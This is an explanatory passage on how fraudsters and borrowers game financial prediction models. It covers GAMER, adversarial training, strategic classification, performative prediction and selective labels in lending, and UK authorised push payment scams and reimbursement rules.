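The incorrect probability is slightly better for a bank that wants to catch fraud. It deters all faking, so the feature is reliable whenever the detector uses it. The fraudster earns five cents more per attempt, but the detector misses 23.1% of frauds instead of 25%. The game's payoffs don't reflect this difference well because every dollar the fraudster wastes counts as a gain for the detector. They also include no loss for false alarms.

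### Results on real transactions

For the real test, the researchers trained the models on transactions between businesses from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on transactions from 28 November to 28 January 2023. Each transaction had 302 features. Customers complained about 200 to 300 transactions a day, and the researchers counted those as fraudulent.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

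F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the simple average of the two is 50%.

| Method | F1 with a neural network | F1 with decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| Best of four kinds of adversarial training | 0.583 | not applicable |
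| The other three kinds | 0.516 to 0.544 | not applicable |
| GAMER | 0.683 | 0.666 |

GAMER's F1 was about 24% higher than ordinary training's with either type of model. The larger average gain in the paper's abstract, 67.5%, comes from a day-by-day comparison using decision trees, in which the ordinary model's F1 fell sharply in January.

Percentage gains are large when the starting figure is small. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is a 300% gain, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.66 is a 10% gain. If Tan and colleagues averaged the daily percentages, the days when the ordinary model did worst would have dominated the result. The 24% figure is a better guide to performance over the two months, although the larger figure reflects how badly the ordinary model failed during the attack.

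The 67.5% comes from a daily comparison with the ordinary model, though the abstract also presents it as an improvement over other methods of making models robust. GAMER's gain over the best adversarial training was about 17%.

Some of GAMER's advantage may have come from the ordinary model's outdated training data, the newest of which were two months old by the end of the test. Retraining that model as complaints arrived might have recovered part of the loss. The fraudsters were also trying to beat the company's old detector, so the replay doesn't show how well they would have adapted to GAMER.

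The F1 scores may not apply to the full stream of transactions either. The training data had two honest transactions for every fraudulent one, but the paper doesn't give the ratio in the test data. At the training ratio, a detector with 68% precision and 68% recall wrongly flags 16% of honest transactions. On a normal day at this company, with about 250 frauds among 110,000 transactions, it would raise roughly 17,600 false alerts and its precision would be about 1%. If the test data had the training ratio, the comparison between methods is still useful, but the company could not use these thresholds.

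Simulations show more clearly how much GAMER lowers performance when nobody is attacking. On a public dataset of online payments, its F1 without an attack was 0.801, compared with 0.830 for the ordinary model and at most 0.609 for adversarial training. Against a simulated fraudster with a large budget, GAMER scored 0.672, the best adversarial training 0.565, and the ordinary model 0.419. GAMER was given the fraudster's true costs in this test, which a real company wouldn't have.

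On the same dataset, GAMER's F1 was up to 16% higher than that of a system that ignored the cost of faking each feature and used every feature half the time. On a dataset of European card payments, it was at most 1.7% higher. Knowing the costs was less important there, and much of the protection came from using features at random.

### GAMER's assumptions

GAMER treats each feature as a separate game, but one purchase can fake several features. An old account comes with an old registration date and perhaps a history of normal payments. Suppose two features each appear to cost $42 to fake, and faking either one gains the fraudster $100 when GAMER uses it. GAMER would use each feature 42% of the time. If a single $42 account fakes both and the gains add up, the fraudster can expect to gain $84 and make a $42 profit, even though the formula was supposed to make faking unprofitable.

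The costs are educated guesses by security experts at the company. The experts sorted the 302 features into high-, medium- and low-cost groups, chose one representative feature from each, and estimated what it would cost to fake that feature if evading the detector were worth $100. Their estimates averaged $81, $72.25 and $42.25, and every feature in a group received the same cost.

With a gain of $100, the published formula gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.7225 and 0.4225. Tan and colleagues report using the square roots of those numbers, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. These values would follow from an approximation in their simulations, which sets the gain from faking a feature to the square root of the product of total profit and cost. With a gain of $100 per feature, faking a low-cost feature would cost $42.25 and bring in an expected $65, so the fraudster would still profit.

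In a simulation, random errors of up to 300% in the costs reduced the average F1 by only 6.5%. GAMER may therefore detect fraud reasonably well even when the experts misjudge the costs. Deterrence is more fragile because it depends on whether faking a feature is profitable. If the price of old accounts halves, the experts need to notice and lower the probability.

The labels are also incomplete. As with card payments, an unreported fraud counts as an honest transaction, so a model that catches it appears to have raised a false alarm. Some customers may complain about transactions that weren't fraudulent.

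No one labelled which features were fake. Tan and colleagues found that the gap between the two models' scores widened after 1 January, as would be expected if fraudsters were falsifying more features. The company's risk department had independently concluded that falsification was behind the losses. But changes in ordinary business around the new year could also have widened the gap, so its size doesn't measure the amount of falsification.

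### When adversarial training helps

Adversarial training did badly on the company's transactions, but Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *FraudBench* that it was the best defence for neural networks on three public datasets. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Under attack, adversarial training raised it from 0.412 to 0.453 for online payments, from 0.501 to 0.577 for simulated card payments and from 0.105 to 0.316 for loan defaults. Cutting extreme values back to a normal range didn't help.

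The size of the attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues changed numerical features by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and trained the model on changes of the same size. The fraudsters in January 2023 faced no such limit. Adversarial training is useful when the attack resembles the training examples, but a fraudster can make larger changes.

*FraudBench* also shows how a test can make a weak model look safe. A loan's monthly instalment must match its amount, interest rate and length. When the researchers ran an attack that ignored this rule and then discarded the impossible records, fewer than four successful changes remained on average. When they corrected the instalment at every step and let the attacker change only features that a borrower could influence, about 2,832 changes succeeded. The model was equally weak in both tests, but nearly all of the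 first attack's attempts produced impossible loans.

For online payments, limiting the attacker to features that a fraudster could control cut the average number of successful changes from 94 to 4. The model relied heavily on information that only the payment company could alter, which left a fraudster little to fake. A bank could use the same comparison to find out which of its own features offer the most protection.

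### Learning from acceptances and refusals

An attacker can learn from a model's decisions without seeing inside it. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fraudster who learned only from whether each payment went through. It tested two detectors, a random forest and a neural network, on simulated payments. Before the attack, their recall was 82% and 81%.

The random forest and the neural network performed very differently under attack. When the fraudster could control every feature, an average of 15% of the first 300 attempts got past the random forest, compared with 72% for the neural network. Over 4,000 attempts, the averages were 75% and 89%. When the fraudster couldn't control features based on customers' and terminals' histories, the random forest let through only 28% of 4,000 attempts, but the neural network let through 97%. A bank that chose between them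 by recall on past payments would not have seen this difference.

These percentages don't predict losses at a real bank. The detectors were simple, and the data contained equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments. The simulated fraudster also received an immediate answer after every attempt and could keep trying. In practice, 4,000 attempts would require a large supply of cards, and some accepted payments would still lead to a blocked card.

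Zeng and colleagues also tried an attack that used only a model's decisions. On a set of card payments, this attack reduced the precision-recall measure for decision trees to 0.002, while a different attack had left it at 0.774, so trees are not safe in general. The result is uncertain because each test sample contained only about ten frauds, and the features were anonymised, so nobody could check whether the altered payments were possible.

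Newer models may need similar tests. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that general-purpose models for tabular data were usually easier to evade than the best conventional alternatives. The study wasn't specific to fraud, so it doesn't show whether payment models such as Ant's or Visa's have the same weakness.

Amazon has seen fraudsters probe its checks. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how fraudulent orders tend to collect just below the line at which the company sends an order to an investigator. The line depends on both the order's price and its risk score. When the true label for an order arrives, Amazon's system gives it the weight

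weight = β × e^(−α × distance from the line)

where α and β are settings that Amazon can adjust. If α is 1, an order two units from the line counts about 14% as much as one on the line. The system therefore learns most from the area where fraudsters are likely to be testing it. It can also give recent orders more weight than old ones.

Butler and colleagues report a visible drop in losses after Amazon introduced the system, but their chart gives no amounts. Unlike GAMER, the system adapts only after fraudsters reveal a new tactic, so the speed of its response still depends on how quickly labels arrive.

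### Deterrence and displacement

Tan and colleagues report that GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% after the payment company deployed it. Daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. This fits the company's earlier experience that more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts after prices rose.

The deployment figures are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be, because Tan and colleagues give no dates or comparison group. Attempts might have fallen anyway as a wave of attacks ended, and the increase in costs is an estimate.

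They also write that, according to regulatory data, attackers moved to other payment platforms when this one became more expensive to attack. They give no numbers, but even partial displacement would make the benefit to the public smaller than the benefit to the company. Suppose the company faced 1,000 attempts a day and GAMER drove away 150 of them. If 10% of those would have succeeded there but 20% succeed at a competitor with a weaker detector, the company would avoid 15 frauds while the competitor suffered 30 more, a net increase of 15. To measure the net effect, a regulator would need attempt and loss figures from all the platforms over the same period.

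## Borrowers who change their behaviour to suit the scoring rule

Loan applicants, most of whom aren't thieves, also learn or guess what a lender's scoring rule rewards and do more of it. In Kenya, where an estimated 27% of adults had a digital loan outstanding in 2018, phone-based lenders score people partly on how they call, text and use apps. Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

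### Gaming and real improvement

A borrower who starts saving every month may become a safer borrower, while one who pays the same £100 into an account and withdraws it every week only looks safer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the difference in terms of P(y | x), here the chance of repayment given an applicant's features. When people improve their circumstances, repayment improves too, so P(y | x) stays the same and the model still works. Gaming changes the features but not repayment, so P(y | x) changes, which is known as real drift.

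Suppose 5% of regular savers default, compared with 15% of other borrowers. There are 300 regular savers, and 100 of the other borrowers learn the trick with the £100. Of the 400 people who now look like savers, 30 default, or 7.5%. Once the lender retrains its model, it charges the genuine savers for the extra risk.

A borrower can genuinely change their behaviour and still mislead the model. If savers repay because they are careful people, persuading a careless person to save may not make them more likely to repay. One proposal is to use only features that affect the outcome, so that changing them improves it, much as studying for an exam can teach students the subject. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, note that this can make predictions less accurate. Their model leaves out changes that improve the outcome, as they acknowledged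 in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

A forged payslip changes the record without changing the applicant's income or behaviour. Adding £5,000 to the stated income takes about as much work as adding £500, so a model in which bigger changes take more work describes forgery poorly. Checking the figure with the employer or the bank is a more direct defence than adjusting the scoring rule.

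### Changing features at a cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a contest between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, and the Contestant then changes some features if the benefit exceeds the cost. The Jury tries to classify the Contestant's original features correctly. Unlike in the fraudster's game, the Jury commits to its rule publicly and chooses it with the Contestant's response in mind.

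Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of at least 60. A loan is worth £50 to each applicant, and gaming the score costs £5 in effort per point, so nobody will add more than 10 points. If the pass mark is 60, applicants with true scores as low as 50 get through. Raising the pass mark to 70 restores the right decisions, but creditworthy applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 then have to put up to £50 worth of effort into gaming the score to get a loan.

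If each point costs half the applicants £10 instead, those applicants can add only five. A pass mark of 70 then refuses those with true scores between 60 and 65. Lowering it to 65 lets them in, but also admits people with true scores as low as 55 who find gaming easy and can add ten points. No pass mark sorts everyone correctly, because the lender can't tell how much of an applicant's score comes from gaming.

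Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a nearly optimal rule when borrowers' costs of gaming it have a certain simple structure, but the problem is computationally hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable. A lender therefore has to simplify the problem and estimate what gaming costs borrowers.

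### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it is for people to change the behaviour a scoring rule uses, in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, from the length of calls to battery levels. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to predictions of characteristics such as income.

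In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that each further change in behaviour costs more than the last. People then stop when the cost of one more action equals the payment for it, so

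change in behaviour = payment per action / cost parameter

The estimated cost parameter for sending texts was about 0.035, or 1/29, which means that paying 1 cent per text would lead people to send about 29 more texts a week. The estimate was 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them, which requires somebody else to call. The estimates for individual behaviours were often imprecise. In one regression, a payment of 1 cent per text produced 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16.1.

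People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule to predict each characteristic. The ordinary one used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, and assumed that behaviour would stay the same. The manipulation-aware rule chose its weights to minimise the average of

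(target − constant − weight × (normal behaviour + weight / cost parameter))²

The last term inside the brackets is the predicted response to the rule itself. When the rule uses several behaviours, it adds up their contributions. If everyone responded equally, the lender could largely correct for gaming by changing the constant. But some people respond much more than others, which makes the behaviour a noisier signal and gaming harder to correct for.

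To predict income, the ordinary rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Given the estimated cost of changing their behaviour, people would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look richer. The manipulation-aware rule subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, so people were predicted to send about three fewer. It also counted evening texts, which are harder to manipulate, instead of incoming texts.

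### Results with and without disclosure

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the target characteristic, the scoring rule and whether participants could see the rule's formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments across all targets, measured as root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

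| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A test on past behaviour would have favoured the ordinary rule, though its advantage when the formula was secret was small and uncertain. Once participants could see the formula, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the two rules' errors after disclosure were $3.68 and $3.48, a gap too small to establish with a sample of that size.

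Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a lender that switches to the manipulation-aware rule and discloses it has 9.3% more error than one that keeps the ordinary rule secret. The manipulation-aware rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret.

Participants who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong: 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% after disclosure. But each challenge lasted less than a week. Real borrowers have longer to experiment and can share what they learn, so a secret rule might deteriorate more in a lending market than it did in these challenges.

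The 11% advantage may be larger than a lender should expect. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose targets partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, and warn that these targets may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error in the table did not come from gaming.

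The cost model was better at choosing between rules than at forecasting losses. It predicted that the ordinary rule's error would reach $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. A lender relying on that forecast would have greatly overestimated the damage from publishing the ordinary rule.

Experiments like this are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the experiment's measurements of how hard each behaviour was to change. In a simulation, a scoring rule based on the guesses achieved most of the possible improvement in predicting income but none in predicting intelligence. Asking staff which features are easy to fake may therefore help, but it isn't a reliable substitute for measurement.

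### When repeated retraining settles down

Lenders more often keep the rule secret and retrain it as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with three behaviours and chose settings in which gaming would do severe damage.

| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| First ordinary rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
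| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Manipulation-aware rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Every ordinary rule looked excellent on its training data but failed when people responded to it. Retraining moved weight away from the behaviour people had gamed, so they stopped gaming it, and the next retraining restored the weight. In a milder simulation using the Kenyan data, the retrained rule almost matched the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, then began to get worse.

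*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the wider class of models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. This can happen even when nobody is gaming the model. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

Suppose a group's default rate, in percent, equals 10 plus half the bank's last prediction. If the bank predicts 10, it observes 15. It predicts 15 next time and observes 17.5, then 18.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. A prediction of 20 produces a default rate of 20, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

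If the default rate rises by more than one percentage point for each point added to the prediction, the predictions keep rising without settling. For example, if each new prediction is 10% plus 1.5 times the last one, the predictions are 10%, 25%, 47.5% and 81.25%. A real default rate can't exceed 100%, and the bank would probably stop lending to the group well before the rate got that high.

Predictions can also alternate. Suppose the bank offers smaller, more manageable loans when it expects more defaults, and the default rate equals 10 minus the last prediction. Starting from 10, the predictions then run 10, 0, 10, 0 indefinitely, although a prediction of 5 would be stable.

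For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here, ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the training objective can change, and γ is the objective's minimum curvature. In the default-rate examples, which use squared error as the objective, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the response is weaker than one for one. The theorem also requires the objective to be smooth enough and curved enough. Otherwise, retraining can fail to settle even when the response is weak.

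Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the alternating example, training on the last two rounds gives predictions of 10, 0, 5, 7.5, 3.75 and 4.4, which approach 5.

A stable prediction can be bad for borrowers. In the first example, the bank settles on a perfectly calibrated prediction of 20%, but only 15% of the group would have defaulted if the bank had kept treating them as a 10% risk. A lender that checks only accuracy would see no reason to change its prediction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is always possible even when predictions influence outcomes, but that the resulting predictions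 are often undesirable.

The Covid pandemic was a different kind of shock because credit models didn't influence the virus. In the example, the pandemic would change the 10, not the half. If the 10 rose to 14, the stable prediction would rise from 20 to 28, and retraining would move it through 24, 26 and 27. The harm that banks reported to the Bank of England in 2020 concerned machine-learning models in general, not just credit scoring. Retraining on pandemic loans was also difficult because payment holidays delayed the defaults that would have shown which borrowers were in trouble.

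### Loans the lender never made

All these examples assume that the lender sees every outcome. In practice, the lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, a problem known as selective labels. Waiting longer, as a card issuer does for disputes, won't reveal whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a repaid loan earns £150 and a default loses £850, so the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 15%. It has 600 salaried applicants with a predicted risk of 5%, and 400 self-employed applicants with a predicted risk of 30%. The prediction for the salaried applicants is right, but the true risk for the self-employed is only 10%.

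| | Predicted risk | True risk | Decision | Defaults the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 salaried applicants | 5% | 5% | Approve | 30 |
| 400 self-employed applicants | 30% | 10% | Refuse | None |

The lender sees 30 defaults among 600 loans, exactly as predicted. Its records don't show that 360 of the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid, or that lending to all 400 would have earned £20,000. Retraining on the 600 loans won't reveal the mistake. If the model had been too optimistic about the self-employed, the lender would have approved them and soon noticed the defaults.

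Refused applicants, whose repayment can't be observed, can far outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, a US online lender, covering 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 refused applications. Without assumptions about how many refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%. The two sets of records aren't fully comparable, because LendingClub sometimes reduced the amount of an approved loan, while the refused applications show the full amount requested.

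Retraining on approved loans can make the error worse, even when no applicant responds to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues give an example in which everyone would repay, but the lender approves only the 10% who have a certain feature. Its simple model treats not having the feature as the opposite of having it. After retraining on the approved applicants, all of whom repaid, the model predicts with as much confidence as its settings allow that the other 90% would default.

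### Random approvals and reject inference

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. The lender in the example could approve 40 of the self-employed applicants this way. If its model were right, it would expect 12 defaults and a net loss of £6,000. At the true risk, it would expect four defaults and a profit of £2,000. Four or fewer defaults would occur only about once in 400 such tests if the model were right, so this small trial could expose the error. Detecting smaller errors would require many more loans, and a test of riskier applicants would lose money and leave some people with debts they couldn't repay.

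*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare set of randomly approved loans from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Among 39,579 loans approved in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Among 1,967 loans approved at random, 66% went bad.

Selection can't explain the whole gap. Monedo had refused another 18,047 applicants, and even if all of them would have defaulted, the bad rate for accepted and refused applicants together would be only 58%. The randomly approved group must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when the loans were made.

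Lenders without random approvals often use reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The crudest version labels them all as defaulters. Other versions use the existing model's predictions of default, sometimes raised because the lender refused these people. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious method that labels only selected applicants. In simulations, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selective labels. They conclude that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve scoring models.

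The researchers had more success with evaluating models. Their method combines accepted and refused applicants, uses an existing score to repeatedly draw plausible outcomes for the refused ones, and averages the results. On Monedo's data, they estimated how often a model would rank a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid. Estimates from accepted loans alone were typically off by 12 percentage points, compared with about one point for the new method. Their results suggest that using the method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%. The method still depends on assumptions about refused applicants, but in simulations even poor assumptions worked better than ignoring those applicants.

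The lender may be unable to tell from its data which assumptions are right. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines reject inference at a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It concludes that the data don't identify the quantity the correction is meant to estimate. In the example of the self-employed applicants, the lender would see the same 600 loans and 30 defaults whether the true risk was 10% or 60%. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses, so the model looks better but misses more of the people who default.

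Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining against the worst plausible case. The lender sets a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repayment, and the method penalises models that would perform badly for some repayment chances within those limits. There is a bound on how far the resulting model can be from the one that full information would produce, and this bound shrinks as the limits get narrower. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. If a lender knows nothing about the people it refuses, the limits are 0% and 100%, and the bound guarantees little. Approving some of these applicants at random can narrow the limits by showing whether they repay.

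## Scams in which the customer authorises the payment

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the scammer tricks the customer into sending the money, whereas card fraudsters and loan applicants get past a model by changing the facts it receives. The victim logs in on their own phone and enters the right password, so the details that an ordinary fraud score checks are genuine. The evidence of deceit is in a phone call or chat that the bank can't see.

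The UK publishes the fullest data on these scams. UK Finance counted 248,070 cases in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, and losses rose 19% to £576.4 million. UK Finance divides the scams into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone legitimate, such as a solicitor, but a scammer supplies different account details. In malicious payee scams, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance is fake.

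| Scam | Group | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Share returned, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Payee | 175,809 | £51.1m | £118.1m | 78% |
| Investment | Payee | 14,893 | £109.4m | £221.5m | 48% |
| Advance fee | Payee | 24,080 | £22.2m | £58.4m | 60% |
| Romance | Payee | 6,335 | £17.8m | £39.2m | 67% |
| Posing as police or bank | Redirection | 6,016 | £90.9m | £55.5m | 80% |
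| Other impersonation | Redirection | 18,435 | £55.8m | £36.9m | 80% |
| Invoice | Redirection | 2,305 | £68.8m | £41.3m | 48% |
| Posing as the boss | Redirection | 197 | £4.8m | £5.6m | 20% |

Redirection losses fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025, while malicious payee losses more than doubled, from £201 million to £437 million.

Malicious payee scams can look more ordinary as they go on. Romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments each, and the first ones are usually small. By the fifth payment, the scammer is an established payee, so a model that treats new payees as risky would give that payment a lower risk score than the first.

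### Name checks and warnings

Before a customer pays someone new, the UK's payee-name check, Confirmation of Payee, can show that the account on a builder's invoice belongs to somebody else. It doesn't help against a scammer selling a car that doesn't exist, who can give the real name on the account. A scammer can also explain a mismatch away, for example by saying that an accountant handles the firm's payments.

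The largest banking groups introduced the check from 2020, covering about 90% of relevant transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned to evaluate its scam rules. Redirection losses have fallen since 2020, as expected if the check worked, but banks also strengthened other controls over the same years, so the totals don't show how much of the fall the check caused.

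Many banks ask customers what a payment is for, then warn them about scams common to that purpose. The bank can also use the answer in its fraud model's score, but the scammer may have chosen it. A victim coached to select "paying a friend" instead of "investment" sees the wrong warning and gives the model false information.

Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and UK Finance thinks advertising and warnings are the likely reason. These scams often work because customers believe a bank might ask them to move their money to a "safe account", and a one-sentence warning can correct that belief. However, an investor who trusts the payee is likely to go ahead despite warnings.

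These totals can't separate the effect of warnings from everything else that changed. Frontier Economics' evaluation can't either, because firms introduced warnings alongside other controls. A bank could measure the effect by randomly showing customers either the old warning or a new one, then counting confirmed scams and abandoned payments in each group. If 1 in 1,000 of these payments were scams and the new warning prevented a fifth of them, the bank would need about 350,000 payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to wait for victims to report the scams. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average, according to a claims firm's data on 594 cases.

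### Scoring the sender and the receiving account

The sending bank can compare a payment with the customer's usual behaviour, including how they use the app. UK mobile networks also send banks real-time signals that help to identify scams in progress. These might show that a customer is on a long call while making a payment, which is indirect evidence that the customer is talking to a scammer.

The receiving bank may know that an account opened last week has taken money from a dozen strangers and passed it on within minutes, a pattern no single victim's bank could see. Suppose the sending bank estimates the chance of a scam at 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. If the receiving account shows a pattern 40 times as common in scams as in honest payments, and this evidence is independent of the sending bank's, the odds rise to 40 to 199, a probability of about 17%.

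Scammers can respond by using new accounts or asking for several small payments. They can also have the victim first move the money to the victim's own account at another firm, so the original bank sees only a transfer between two accounts with the same owner.

Most of the 23 firms that gave Frontier Economics data had improved their monitoring of outgoing and incoming payments since April 2023, and 12 used outside technology providers. Sharing data in real time was still difficult. A shared system has little value until many firms join, and the cost of joining may be high for small firms relative to what they gain.

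False alarms are a problem here too. In the first year of the reimbursement rule, scams accounted for about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. Software that stopped every scam but also 1% of legitimate payments by value would hold up about £86 of legitimate money for every £1 of scam money.

### Holds, calls and coached victims

Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed UK banks to delay a suspicious outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the instruction, instead of the usual next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, and it is liable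 for any resulting interest or charges.

Holding a payment gives the bank time to ask the receiving bank about the account, and another victim may report the same account in the meantime. A hold also weakens any scam that depends on urgency, but a romance scammer who has spent months winning someone's trust can probably wait four days or persuade the victim to pay from another bank.

A call from staff is the bank's best chance of learning what the scammer has told the customer. Firms told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often had to speak to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". But scammers prepare victims for the bank's questions. Some pose as police and recruit the victim for an undercover investigation of supposed fraud at a bank branch. A cashier asking what the money is for may then seem to confirm the story, and the victim thinks that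 lying to the cashier helps the police.

A coached answer resembles the faked features that GAMER is meant to guard against, except that an honest customer gives it. Staff can therefore learn more from details the scammer didn't prepare the customer for, or from facts they can check without relying on the customer.

In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff contacted the police through the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains staff to spot scams, and officers arrested the two roofers.

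UK Finance credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million of prevented losses in 2025. The estimate of prevented losses depends on what customers would have done without the call. Branches accounted for only 1% of scam payments that year, though 6% of losses, while mobile banking accounted for 79% of payments.

### The reimbursement rule of October 2024

Before October 2024, a voluntary code covered most large banks. Its members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost to APP scams in 2023. Other firms repaid 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The firms that received the scam payments generally repaid nothing.

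The rule that took effect on 7 October 2024 made repayment mandatory for eligible claims. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay another UK account through Faster Payments. The victim's bank must usually repay the money, less any deductions, within five business days, and the receiving firm covers half of the repayment. The Bank of England introduced similar requirements for CHAPS, which handles high-value transfers.

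The main limits are:

- Firms don't have to repay more than £85,000 per claim, and can deduct an excess of up to £100.
- Victims must report the scam within 13 months.
- A bank can refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning or failing to report the scam promptly. The bank has to show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.
- Neither the excess nor the care requirement applies if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.
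- The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, disputes about the quality of goods, or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

Claims also give both banks labels for their models, but the labels miss scams whose victims don't claim. In a PSR survey, only half of APP scam victims sought reimbursement.

Sending firms recovered stolen money worth only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so most of the money victims received came from the firms.

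### Repayments under the rule

Three published repayment rates use different denominators.

| Source | Losses counted | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, 2025 | All APP scams, including business and international payments | 61% |
| Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | Consumers' UK Faster Payments scams, including many that the rule excludes | 65% |
| PSR (2026), October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that firms accepted as reimbursable | 88% |

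Consumers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms classed about 301,500 of them as reimbursable, so the 88% doesn't mean that victims recovered 88% of all their losses. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

Frontier Economics' figure is the best for comparing repayment before and after the rule, because it covers the same kinds of losses in both periods. The share repaid rose from 54% to 65%. It still ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because firms record claims differently. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, while others never gave this reason.

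### Why one set of figures fell and another rose

Frontier Economics found that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect, while UK Finance reported a 19% rise in 2025. The figures differ partly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. If a bank closed the claim for a 2023 investment scam in 2025, UK Finance includes it in its 2025 total, but Frontier Economics counts it in the period before the rule.

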